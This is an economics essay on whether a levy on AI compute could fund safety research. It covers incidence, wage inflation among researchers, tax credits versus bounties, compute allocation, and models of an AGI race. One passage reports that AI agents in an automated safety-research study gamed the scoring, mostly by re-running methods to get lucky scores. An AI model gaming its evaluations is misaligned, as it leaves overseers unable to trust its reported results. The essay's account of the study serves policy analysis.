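### Levies that pay for an industry's own research

Australian farmers pay statutory levies on what they produce, and the money goes to research bodies that serve their own industries. Grain growers pay about 1 percent of the value of most crops. The government matches the research spending up to a limit.

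The Australian Academy of Science's *Data centres alone won't make Australia an AI nation*, published in October 2026, proposes a similar levy for AI. AI providers, the largest cloud companies and data-centre operators would pay 2.5 percent of their revenue for national computing infrastructure and AI research. The proposal does not list safety research as a use of the money. The Academy has previously asked for 200 million dollars a year for high-performance computing and data, which a 2.5 percent levy would raise from 8 billion dollars of revenue. Because the levy falls on revenue at three stages, it would favour companies that operate at all three, as a tax on every sale of tokens would.

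A levy that funds research can repay the industry if the research cuts costs by more than the levy adds. Suppose a levy adds 1 dollar to the cost of growing a tonne of wheat and pays for a new variety that cuts the cost by 3 dollars, so the cost falls by 2 dollars overall. Whatever share of a cost increase growers pass on to buyers, they pass on about the same share of a cost cut. Growers and buyers therefore both gain, and both would lose if the new variety saved only 50 cents. Each side's share of the benefit is about the same as its share of the levy, so it matters less who pays.

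However, the benefit has to reach the people who bear the levy. Foreign growers who adopt the new variety without paying could sell more wheat and push down the world price, leaving less for the growers who funded it. The saving also comes years after the payments. And it must lower the cost of each tonne. If research saved every farm a fixed sum, the price would not change and buyers would gain nothing.

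A chip levy that paid for more efficient chips could meet these conditions. Safety research mostly doesn't, because it doesn't make compute cheaper. If it prevents a catastrophe, nearly everyone benefits, including people who never buy compute. In the two-seller example with d at 0.75, buyers would pay 80 cents more for each dollar of levy and get no cheaper chips later. Farmers pay for research they can expect to profit from, whereas the argument for making companies pay is that their work puts others at risk.

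Safety research could repay companies for the levy if it lowered the cost of something they had to buy. The Academy separately wants companies that train high-risk AI agents in Australia, or use Australian infrastructure, to prove that those systems are safe. If a developer had to spend the equivalent of 2 percent of its compute bill on that proof, research that halved the cost would save enough to cover a 1 percent levy. Without the requirement, a developer that skipped the tests would save nothing when they became cheaper. Research that makes AI products more reliable could also raise what customers will pay, but companies already have a reason to fund that work themselves.

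Yi's main argument is that a charge affects prices differently when one of the competitors collects it. When d is 0.75, a government tax raises both sellers' prices by 80 cents per dollar of tax. If one seller collects the charge on every device instead, its own price rises by 65 cents and its rival's by 75 cents, which pushes customers towards the collector. A research fund that Nvidia controlled and could spend on its own products would have some of the same effect.

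### Data that would settle who pays

The most useful data would be the prices buyers actually pay for the same model of chip, and the number sold, before and after a levy. If neither the price including the levy nor the number sold changed, sellers would be absorbing the levy. If the price rose by the full levy and sales held steady, buyers would be bearing it without cutting back. A higher price and lower sales would support the critics' claim that a levy reduces the use of compute.

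Recent US tariffs provide a partial test of who would pay a compute levy. Amiti and colleagues include semiconductors among the goods covered by the national-security tariffs added in late 2025 and early 2026. Monthly customs records give the value and quantity of imports by product and country. But dividing value by quantity gives an average price, which rises when buyers move to a newer, more expensive chip even if no individual price has changed. Many AI chips also enter the country inside servers. The duties collected on all imports come to only about two thirds of what the legal rates would suggest, partly because of exemptions, so researchers would need to know which shipments were actually taxed.

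The effect of a 1 percent levy on prices would be even harder to detect, since the rent for an H100 chip rose by 22 percent in about a month in 2026 without any levy. A government could introduce the levy at different times for different types of chip, in random order, and compare the prices of taxed and untaxed chips. Sellers of untaxed chips may also raise their prices, so the comparison would understate how much of the levy buyers pay unless the data also covered places with no levy.

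Researchers would also need to know which sellers were at full capacity and which contracts let a seller add new taxes to the price. They would need price records that start at least a year before the announcement, because sellers may start changing their prices as soon as they expect the levy.

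## Whether the money buys more safety research or only dearer research

Revenue from a compute levy makes AI safer only if it pays for research that nobody would otherwise have done. Research needs trained people and compute, and both are scarce. If few people can do safety research, agencies, charities and AI companies will bid for the same people, and the new money will raise researchers' pay more than the amount of research.

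### What federal money did to scientists' pay

Most research spending pays salaries, and the number of scientists changes little when salaries rise. Using US survey data on wages, Goolsbee (1998) found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that a significant fraction of increased government research spending went into higher pay, especially for physicists, aeronautical engineers and others in fields related to defence. The usual estimates of what research programmes achieve may therefore be 30 to 50 percent too high. At those rates, a programme credited with 100 million dollars of additional research produced between 67 and 77 million dollars' worth.

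Postrel's magazine column *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) adds that the data cover 1968 to 1994. Aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers gained from federal research spending, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not. This makes it more likely that the spending caused the increases, because a general rise in engineers' pay would have reached both groups. Postrel writes that most of the money went into salaries, which goes further than Goolsbee's own summary. An overestimate of 30 to 50 percent implies that roughly a quarter to a third of the money went into salaries.

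Higher pay also affects employers who receive no federal money. Goolsbee's example is a computer manufacturer that has to pay its electrical engineers more because government projects want them too. The company can then afford less research of its own, so part of the public research replaces private research.

Safety researchers may be easier to find than aeronautical engineers were, because people who already work on making AI models more powerful have many of the necessary skills and might switch within months. Training newcomers takes longer. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, argues that subsidies for hiring scientists fail if the education system does not supply more of them. By the same reasoning, some of the levy's revenue should go to fellowships and doctoral places, though these would add researchers only after several years.

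### Seven billion dollars for 1,100 people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), an online post that lists the field's organisations, estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical tasks. These figures are rough because the writer guessed each organisation's size from its staff page, LinkedIn and its publications. One reader thought the true number could be 50 to 100 percent higher.

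If each of the 1,100 people costs 400,000 dollars a year, as in the early grant proposal, the field costs 440 million. A 1 percent compute levy would add 7 billion, making the budget about 16.9 times as large. Suppose that all the money pays salaries, everyone earns the same and the current funders keep paying. Let E be the elasticity of the supply of researchers with respect to their pay. The budget is pay multiplied by the number of researchers, so:

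new pay = old pay × 16.9^(1 / (1 + E))

new number = old number × 16.9^(E / (1 + E))

The table applies these formulas to a low and a high elasticity. Both are illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured the real one.

| Elasticity of supply (E) | Researchers | Pay per researcher | Rent within the 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,800 | 2.6 million dollars | 4.7 billion dollars |
| 3 | 9,200 | 810,000 dollars | 1.8 billion dollars |

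The rent, meaning pay above what it took to attract or keep each researcher, is a transfer. The rest is the resource cost of the extra research, which is 2.3 billion dollars in the low case and 5.3 billion in the high case. Collecting the levy also loses value, up to 2.9 billion dollars a year by the earlier estimate if chips carry high markups. At that upper figure, the loss would exceed the resource cost of the extra research in the low case.

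A smaller programme would pay less for each additional researcher. With an elasticity of 0.5, the first one costs 1.2 million dollars, of which 400,000 is their pay and 800,000 is raises for existing researchers. If the government spends the whole 7 billion, each additional researcher costs 4.1 million on average.

Other funders would suffer as the computer manufacturer did. A charity that now spends 10 million dollars a year to pay 25 researchers could afford fewer than 4 on the same budget in the low case and 12 in the high case.

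Some recruits would come from capability teams, which would also slow capability research. Supporters of the levy would welcome that, but AI companies would bid to keep their staff. *Defensive Hiring* sets out a theory in which established companies recruit researchers partly to raise wage costs for potential rivals, which works best when the supply of researchers is inelastic. A large AI company could therefore gain from a bidding war that a university could not afford.

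A levy that raised 7 billion dollars in its first year would bring in money much faster than the field could hire. Technical safety staff have increased by about 21 percent a year, according to the *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. At that rate, a field of 1,100 people would take about 11 years to reach the 9,200 in the high case.

### AI systems that do safety research

AI systems might relieve the shortage of researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more research directions than people to pursue them, and they built AI agents to do some of the work. Anthropic published a broader test in August 2026.

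In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known faults of language models, such as deception, agreeing with whatever the user believes, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked for up to 48 hours and shared their results. They read the literature, devised ways to retrain a small model, and tested each with about 30 minutes of training on a single GPU. A separate program scored the models, so the agents never saw the test questions. The top-ranked methods also improved results on a hidden test for all ten faults, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

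Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in technical safety had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20 percent for the researchers, according to Anthropic. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

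Chen and colleagues do not present this as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which suggests human ideas are not the bottleneck for this kind of work.

The study covers only faults that someone has already defined and can score. An agent has no target if nobody has noticed a fault, or if the fault appears only after days of work. The retrained models also followed instructions less well in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The study's check on general ability missed these drops because its tests were too small to distinguish them from chance. The monitoring program also caught agents cheating with 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. Anthropic sells the model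 that performed well here, so independent replication would be valuable.

Cheap AI agents do not necessarily make the supply of research more elastic. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of a researcher's time and AI systems can take over 60 of them. The same people can then finish two and a half times as many projects. But each project still needs 40 human hours, so new money has to attract more people, and the response to it still depends on E. Supply depends mainly on compute only for tasks that AI systems can do from start to finish. In Chen and colleagues' work, people still choose or build the tests, and people who can do this may be the hardest to find.

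### Who pays when research fails

How the government hands out money also affects how much research it gets. Suppose a safety project costs $1 million and has a 1 in 5 chance of success.

| Method | Government pays if the project fails | Government pays if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | 1 million dollars | 1 million dollars |
| 25% tax credit | 250,000 dollars | 250,000 dollars |
| Bounty of 5 million dollars | nothing | 5 million dollars |

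Grants and bounties both cost the government about 5 million dollars per success, but a small team that can't afford to lose 1 million would demand a larger bounty or not take part.

With the credit, the company pays 750,000 dollars whatever happens, so it goes ahead only if the project is worth at least that much to it. Most safety research that mainly protects outsiders would fail this test. In *Catalytic Regulation*, the law professor Arbel (2026) argues for rewarding safety work and sees the credit as a way to change how companies divide money they already have. He models it on the 1983 US tax credit for rare-disease drugs. But a company can sell a drug it develops, while a lab may earn nothing extra from finding a way to prevent a catastrophe.

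*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give companies a credit worth 25 percent of any increase in their spending on safety and security research over the previous year. The credit would end after ten years unless Congress renewed it. The comparison with the previous year stops companies from collecting money for work they already do, but it also weakens the incentive. A company that raises its safety budget from 100 to 120 million dollars and keeps it there receives 5 million in the first year and nothing in later years. One that alternates between 100 and 140 million spends the same on average and receives 10 million every second year. Comparing each year with a fixed starting year would remove this reward for uneven spending.

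Arbel and Mirit Eyal propose a wider plan, summarised in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*. It combines credits for safety research and for customers who buy safe AI products with rising tax penalties for companies that do not comply. The penalties would fund public safety research. This resembles an earmarked levy, but as more companies complied, the revenue would shrink and research groups that depended on it would lose funding.

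### What the government can check

A grant agency can check that researchers spent the money on the project they described, but it can't easily tell whether they spent it well.

The Americans for Responsible Innovation tax credit would let companies relabel a lot of ordinary product work as safety research, since it covers eight kinds of research, including data privacy and human-AI collaboration. Companies would have to publish their findings, which would expose some of the relabelling. Arbel calls the difficulty of separating safety work from capability work the most serious objection to subsidies, because more capable models score better on many safety tests. He and Eyal propose audits. Relabelling a project is simple, so Arbel's argument that a company wouldn't design an elaborate scheme to obtain a modest subsidy doesn't address it.

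For bounties, the government needs a test that nobody can pass by cheating. The Anthropic study offers a partial model, with hidden questions, a separate scorer, and a plan that the agents could not change after seeing their results. In 26 of the 39 cases of cheating, the agent re-ran the same method hoping to score higher by chance, and this was the only kind of cheating that ever reached the top three. A bounty should therefore limit the number of entries or retest the winner with new questions. It should also test other abilities thoroughly, or the government could pay for a model that lies less but follows instructions worse.

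Bounties also lead several teams to work on the same problem. If five teams each spend 1 million dollars on the project with a 1 in 5 chance, and their chances are independent, at least one succeeds 67 percent of the time. Grants for five different projects with the same odds cost the same and produce one success on average. Parallel attempts make sense when one result is urgent, but teams competing for a prize have a reason to keep their findings secret, which slows everyone down. When Chen and colleagues stopped their agents from reading each other's results, the agents closed 17 percent of the gap instead of 23, although this comparison rests on single runs.

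Arbel suggests non-cash rewards for companies that lead on safety, such as priority in government purchasing and a presidential medal. These are the closest to bounties among his proposals, but they would be harder to judge because they would reward a company's record instead of a stated result.

### When developers cut their own safety budgets

Developers already pay for some safety research because dangerous failures would drive customers away. If a developer plans to spend 100 million dollars on testing tools and a public programme produces 40 million dollars' worth of the same tools, the developer can cut its own spending to 60 million. Total spending on the tools would stay at 100 million, and the developer would have 40 million more for capability research. Public work could instead increase private safety spending if it makes private testing more useful. For example, a better method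 for finding hidden faults might lead a company to run more tests.

Grants to companies also risk funding projects that the companies would undertake anyway. Wallsten, in *The R&D Boondoggle*, says a government would have to penalise officials who fund such projects, and considers this difficult to do. Grants for work that no company would do alone, such as research on other companies' models, carry less of this risk.

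A government could also require companies to maintain their spending, but it would need a reliable starting figure. In 2023 OpenAI promised a safety team 20 percent of the compute the company had secured. According to Arbel, the team got only 1 or 2 percent, and OpenAI disbanded it less than a year after the promise. A promise is a poor starting figure, and company accounts may not be much better. Gan reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool and does not assess it by workload. Using approximate labels for one week, the company estimates that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety.

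Even so, the estimate shows how much a developer could cut. Anthropic spent 5.56 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. If 70 percent of that paid for research, which is a guess, safety research used compute worth about 0.9 billion dollars a year. That is about twice the 440 million dollars used in the example above for the whole field's salaries.

### Where the compute comes from

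Spending the levy's revenue on compute for safety research changes who bears the levy. Suppose the amount of compute is fixed and private buyers spend 700 billion dollars on it whatever the price. The government collects 7 billion and spends it on compute for safety research. Private and public buyers together then pay 707 billion dollars for the same chips, and sellers still receive 700 billion after the levy. The price including the levy rises by 1 percent, so private buyers get 1 percent less compute. When supply is fixed, sellers bear the levy only if the government spends the revenue on something other than compute.

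Someone therefore has to give up compute, and Gan asks who should. The paper models one AI lab during an 18-month "takeoff", when its systems progress from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. At full speed, the lab uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

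At every moment there is some chance that people lose control of AI for good. Part of this danger builds up with time spent at a given level of capability, and part comes with each advance to a higher level. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger. Half of this learning happens without any dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share:

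speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%)

Raising the safety share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by about a fifth.

A regulator reduces the risk as far as possible within two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff, which is about two months' worth. No level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

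If customers give up the compute, capability advances on schedule. The value of services depends on the square root of the compute behind them, so the lab can take 22 percent of the customers' compute while reducing that value by 11.5 percent. The customers' share of compute falls to 35.2 percent, the share for safety research rises to 14.8 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent.

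Taking the compute from capability research slows progress. Halving capability research's share would delay the end of the takeoff by about four months. That leaves more time to learn before the most dangerous levels, but it also keeps the lab at each level for longer. In the baseline, the extra learning matters more. At the 14.8 percent allocation, taking compute from capability research removes 25 percent more danger than taking the same amount from customers.

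The delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research no longer needs once the takeoff ends. If all of that compute can serve them, their share of compute rises to 95 percent, so they lose a lot from each month of delay. If none of it can, perhaps because the lab built its data centres for training, their share only returns to 45 percent and they lose little.

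| Customers' share of compute after the takeoff | Danger removed per unit of service lost, compute from customers | Danger removed per unit of service lost, compute from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

Customers are the cheaper source when their share after the takeoff is above 63.5 percent, and capability research is cheaper when it is below that.

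When safety research gets its compute matters more than where that compute comes from. The lab has little compute at first and its models are weak, so customers lose little if safety research takes a large share early, and the knowledge gained reduces the danger for the rest of the takeoff. Gan's best plan without cuts to capability research starts safety with more than a third of all compute and returns it to 5 percent halfway to the final level of capability. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent when the starting risk is lower. Allowing cuts to capability research as well lowers the 51 percent figure by less than one percentage point.

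### How much the risk figures depend on assumptions

These probabilities are conditional scenarios, and Gan says they are not estimates. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group. Gan sets the effectiveness of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk to 40 percent, which is also the group's judgement. Because Gan assumes that safety research works well and calculates how best to use it, the fall from 75 to 51 percent is not evidence that it works. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff. If the danger continues, one of the paper's fixed allocations leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99 percent.

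A 1 percent levy would move much less compute than Gan's plans would. If it raised the safety share from 5 to 6 percent at the customers' expense, Gan's formulas imply that the risk would fall from 75 to about 73 percent. Starting from a risk of 1 percent, the same proportional cut in danger would remove 0.06 percentage points. That is more than 70 times what Jones's baseline formula predicts for the research funded by ten years of the levy. Neither figure is measured, and the gap between them is large enough to determine whether the levy is worthwhile.

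The 63.5 percent threshold also depends on the assumptions. If capability research takes more than 64 percent of the lab's compute at the start, it is the cheaper source no matter how much compute customers can use later. If it takes less than 42 percent, customers are always the cheaper source. Capability research also becomes the cheaper source in every case if the regulator lets customers lose more than about 30 percent of their services.

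Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from this that extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and the company's internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

### Taxing customer use or taxing training

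Gan's model has no taxes or prices, so any lesson for a levy is an inference. A levy on customer use, such as a token tax, seems similar to taking compute from customers, and a levy on training seems similar to taking it from capability research. If so, a government should tax customer use if research takes a modest share of compute and the compute released at the end of the takeoff can serve customers. It should tax training if research already takes most of the compute, as it may at Anthropic.

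But under a levy, a lab still decides how to divide its compute. In Gan's model, the regulator keeps capability research at 50 percent while customers give up part of their share. A tax on customer use alone makes selling compute less profitable, which gives the lab a reason to move some of it into capability research. That would speed up the takeoff, which the tax's supporters want to slow. A government that taxed only customer use would therefore also need to limit research compute.

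A tax on training pushes labs to shift compute towards serving customers. It would also fall on safety researchers who train models, as the Anthropic agents did, unless the law exempted them. An exemption, like a tax credit, would require officials to separate safety work from capability work. A uniform levy on all compute avoids both problems, but it gives a lab little reason to change how it divides its compute.

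Research that helps officials tell the two kinds of work apart may be a good early use of the revenue. Gan also considers a regulator that must choose a fixed allocation without knowing how safety research works. In the worst case, when all the released compute can serve customers, the chosen allocation leaves the probability of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than the best choice made with that knowledge would. Knowing in advance whether safety work also advances capability would remove that loss, but knowing whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

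## What changes when AI companies can enter and leave

The estimates so far hold the set of AI companies fixed, which is reasonable for a few months. Over a longer period, a company that no longer expects to earn back the cost of its next model will stop training models, and investors who might have backed a new company will put their money elsewhere. Under free entry, companies enter or leave the market until none expects more than a normal return. A levy that at first only reduces profits then changes the number of companies, and so what customers can buy.

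### A levy on eleven companies

Suppose 11 companies sell AI services that are similar but not identical. One is better at writing code, another at reading contracts. Customers spend a total of 110 billion dollars a year on these services, whatever the prices. Each company spends 2 billion dollars a year on compute to train its models, however many customers it has. It also buys compute to run them, in proportion to its sales. Apart from the levy, the price of compute stays constant. The numbers are invented, but the structure follows the widely used model in Dixit and Stiglitz's *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity* (1977).

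The elasticity of substitution is 5, so a company that raises its price by 1 percent while its rivals keep theirs the same loses about 5 percent of its sales. It gains 1 percent of the price on each unit it still sells and loses its margin on the 5 percent it no longer sells. The gain equals the loss when the margin is a fifth of the price, so the price is 1.25 times the running cost. Each company therefore takes in 10 billion dollars, spends 8 billion on running its models and has 2 billion left, which just pays for training, so no company has a reason to enter or leave.

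A 10 percent levy on training compute raises each company's training bill from 2 billion to 2.2 billion dollars. The bill doesn't depend on how much the company sells, so it doesn't affect the price the company sets. If no companies enter or leave, the levy works like a tax on pure profit. Each company earns 200 million dollars less, and prices and sales stay the same.

But every company now earns less than the normal return. When one of them gives up, its 10 billion dollars of sales go to the other ten, which then take in 11 billion each. A fifth of that is 2.2 billion, enough to cover training and the levy, so the other ten stay. In general:

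number of companies = total spending / (5 × training cost)

Multiplying the training cost by 1.1 therefore leaves 1/1.1 of the companies, a fall of 9.1 percent. The price hasn't changed, so 110 billion dollars still buys the same number of units.

Customers have lost one of their 11 choices, however. Dixit and Stiglitz use a measure of output that counts variety, because people who like two products equally usually prefer some of each to a double helping of one. When all companies are the same size and the elasticity is 5, it becomes:

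output adjusted for variety = total units × (number of companies)^(1/4)

The exponent is 1/(elasticity − 1), which is a quarter here. Raising 10/11 to that power gives 0.976, so adjusted output falls by 2.4 percent.

A levy on running costs, such as a token tax, raises the cost of each unit by 10 percent. The price is still 1.25 times that cost, so it also rises by 10 percent, and the same spending buys 9.1 percent fewer units (1/1.1 = 0.909). Each company still takes in 10 billion dollars and keeps a fifth of it for training, so none leaves, and customers bear the whole levy. A levy on chips covers both training and running, so it combines the two effects and reduces adjusted output by 11.2 percent (0.909 × 0.976 = 0.888).

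| 10 percent levy on | Companies | Price | Total units | Output adjusted for variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, fixed set of companies | no change | no change | no change | no change |
| Training, free entry | −9.1% | no change | no change | −2.4% |
| Running costs, free entry | no change | +10% | −9.1% | −9.1% |
| Both, free entry | −9.1% | +10% | −9.1% | −11.2% |

Customers lose a similar amount per dollar raised under either levy, about 1.30 dollars with the levy on training and 1.25 with the levy on running costs. The training levy appears much gentler mainly because training is a fifth of the compute bill. Once the eleventh company has left, the training levy raises 2 billion dollars, and customers lose variety worth about 2.6 billion to them. The levy on running costs raises 8 billion and costs customers 10 billion.

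These results depend on how different the services are. The training levy lowers adjusted output by 4.7 percent with an elasticity of 3 and by about 1.1 percent with an elasticity of 10. The results depend even more on the assumption that customers spend a fixed sum. If a 1 percent rise in the overall price of AI services made customers buy 2 percent less, both levies would drive out about 12 percent of the companies. Adjusted output would fall by 6 percent under the training levy and by 22 percent under the levy on running costs.

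The exits would also take time. A company that has already paid to train a model will keep selling it as long as customers pay more than it costs to run, so a training levy drives nobody out until the next model is due. Many AI companies lose money now and hope to dominate later. Because their expected return includes the chance of dominating, they may stay longer than a company with the same accounts in an ordinary industry.

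### Whether there were too many companies

Losing a company would do no harm if the market had too many to begin with. *A Strategic Freight Market Model for Liner Shipping* (2026) cites Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston's classic 1986 result that free entry can produce the wrong number of companies when each pays its own fixed cost and newcomers take customers from existing sellers. If all 11 AI models did the same job equally well, the eleventh would add nothing, and the economy could save the 2 billion dollars of compute used to train it.

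When the services differ, the eleventh company is worth having. Dixit and Stiglitz find that the market in their model has the best possible number of companies, as long as each has to cover its own costs. If the government could subsidize some of those costs, the best number would be higher. A twelfth company in the example would have about 1.83 billion dollars left after running costs, less than the 2 billion it needs for training, so it stays out. Customers would value the extra choice at about 2.4 billion. After subtracting the cost of training and leaving out profits that only move between companies, the economy would gain about 0.4 billion. A training levy moves the market further from that higher number of companies.

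The conclusion depends on a constant elasticity. In Dixit and Stiglitz's more general version, companies are too large and too few if each captures a growing share of its product's value as it sells more. If the share shrinks, there are too many companies.

*Staged Entry* (Del Prato and Zacchia, 2025) extends the theory to companies that pay to enter in two stages and learn more about their prospects at each stage, as an AI company might by training a small model before a large one. With constant elasticity and given entry costs, a tax on entry still brings no gain. A tax can help when newcomers raise one another's costs, and a subsidy can help when they learn from one another. AI companies probably do both, since they compete for scarce chips and researchers while building on one another's published methods. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

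### Exemptions for small companies

Lawmakers could protect newcomers by exempting companies below a certain size, but a sudden cutoff could discourage companies from growing past it. Suppose a 10 percent levy applies to the whole compute bill of any company that spends 100 million dollars or more a year. A company just below the line pays nothing, and one that reaches it owes 10 million. If each extra dollar of compute brought in 1.30 dollars, no company would choose a bill between 100 and 150 million dollars, because the levy would exceed the extra profit. Companies would stay just under 100 million until they could expand past 150 million.

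Senator Sanders's bill could have a much steeper cliff. If its threshold of 200 million dollars in AI sales is a simple cut-off, a company that just crosses it would lose half its shares instead of none. Because the tax is charged only once, the problem is limited to the period used to measure sales, but a company near the threshold would have a strong reason to delay signing customers until that period ended.

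An allowance prevents a sudden jump in the levy when a company's spending crosses a threshold. If every company pays a 10 percent levy only on its compute spending above 100 million dollars, a company that grows to 105 million owes half a million. The treasury loses little revenue from large companies. One with a compute bill of 2 billion owes 190 million instead of 200 million.

A larger allowance can more than offset the levy's effect on the number of companies. In the 11-company example, suppose the levy falls on running costs and exempts each company's first billion dollars of compute. Each company then saves 100 million dollars a year regardless of its price, which works like a grant for being in the market. The price still rises by 10 percent, but the market supports about 5 percent more companies than before the levy. Adjusted output falls by 7.9 percent instead of 9.1 percent, and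 the levy raises 6.8 billion dollars instead of 8 billion.

Companies would also try to qualify by splitting up. Two subsidiaries with bills of 90 million dollars each would fall below a 100-million-dollar threshold that their parent would cross, so the law would have to count related companies together. A small company that rents a finished model from a large one would be harder to deal with, because the training compute appears in the large company's accounts.

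A levy charged only on training runs above a certain size would fall on companies training the most powerful models and spare those that only use AI, such as an insurer checking claims. This partly answers the objection that a flat levy taxes safe and dangerous uses alike. Companies might keep their runs just below the threshold to avoid the levy, which would raise no money but would please supporters who want to slow frontier AI development. The threshold would need regular revision, because better training methods produce more capable models from the same amount of compute.

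### Whether fewer companies make AI safer

Exemptions that keep small companies in business preserve variety, but they may also make AI less safe if the main danger is that companies race one another.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) treat the race to build it as a contest in which every team bears its costs whether or not it wins. They expect the number of teams to stay small because only the most competitive take part. A levy adds to the cost of taking part, and the weakest team would be the first to leave.

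Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study a race to build AGI in which each company divides limited resources between safety and speed, which raises its chance of winning. When more companies share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe if someone builds it.

They also identify a critical number of companies, below which a company can expect to gain from AGI. Above that number, as in Tan's model, companies race even though they expect to lose, because staying out would not protect them. In an account from UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda says that these companies may as well take part and hope to win.

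The critical number matters for a levy because it determines what happens when companies have less to spend. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer when there are few companies, since some of the extra goes to safety, but more dangerous when there are many. If a levy left a small group of companies intact but poorer, AGI would arrive later and be more dangerous. If the levy drove one of them out, having fewer companies would reduce the danger. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's racing model leaves out entry, so it captures only the effect on companies that stay. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and progress. A levy takes money from the remaining companies instead of supporting them, unless the government returns some of it for safety work.

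*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar race. It extends the takeoff model from Gan's work on safety compute to several labs competing for a commercial prize. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have at stake. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to use for capability research, while safety research stays at 5 percent.

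| Labs | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule sets the research share that is best for the labs as a group. The other rows follow from how large a cut in danger a lab requires before it will accept another month of delay. With N labs, the smallest cut it will accept, measured in the hazard that builds up over the takeoff, is:

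N × 0.25% + (N − 1) × π × 7.5%

A month's delay costs 0.25 percent in postponed profits. The formula multiplies this by N because each lab counts only 1/N of the danger its speed creates. The other term reflects the contest, in which a faster lab takes some of the prize from each of its N − 1 rivals. The prize's share of what the labs have at stake, π, is 0.6 with two labs and 0.5 with three. The required cut is 5 percent with two labs and 8.25 percent with three, compared with 0.25 percent under the common rule.

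The share of the racing that is due to the contest depends on whether the contest is removed before or after each lab is made to count all the danger it creates. If the prize first stopped depending on speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab first had to count all the danger it creates, the probability would fall to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards would close only the last 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger values every gain from speed, including the prize, three times too highly. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. When the starting risk is 25 percent, the shares are 69 and 20 percent, and their average is 44 percent.

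If a levy left all three labs in the race, it would not change the prize or the share of the danger that each lab ignores. More expensive compute might still slow the labs, but the model has no prices, so it cannot show this. If only one lab slowed down, the effect would be limited. When one lab alone adopts the common-rule share, its rivals cut their research from 50 percent of compute to 35, and the risk falls to 57 percent.

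Gan assumes that each lab brings its own compute, so a lab that leaves takes its chips with it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume a fixed pool of chips, so the remaining labs get the chips of any lab that leaves. Both find that fewer labs are safer, so the result has some support beyond either set of assumptions. But Gan's percentages again start from an assumed risk of 75 percent. When the assumed risk is below about 12 percent, the model cannot reproduce labs that choose to spend half their compute on research, so it is of little use to someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent.

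Two companies may be enough for a dangerous race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. The danger depends on how far AI is ahead of that knowledge. When the companies are level with each other, they pause if AI is only slightly ahead of safety knowledge and race if it is far ahead. Racing remains possible even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as AI can. Levy-funded research could therefore speed up safety knowledge a great deal without ending the race.

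### Competition and everyday failures

These models concern catastrophes, but competition can have the opposite effect on ordinary failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer wrong legal advice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that owns a language model and several rivals that build products on it. Failures cost the rivals money, through fines or a damaged reputation, and both they and the owner can pay for extra safety training. A rival with fewer failures has lower costs and takes customers from the others. The rivals therefore spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The owner may spend too little, because the rivals keep part of the benefit of its work.

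When a company has more rivals, it sells less and has less reason to pay for its own safety training. The owner's training improves every product, so the owner's incentive to train grows with the number of rivals. An additional company can reduce the safety training behind each product when there are only a few companies, but increases it when the market is crowded.

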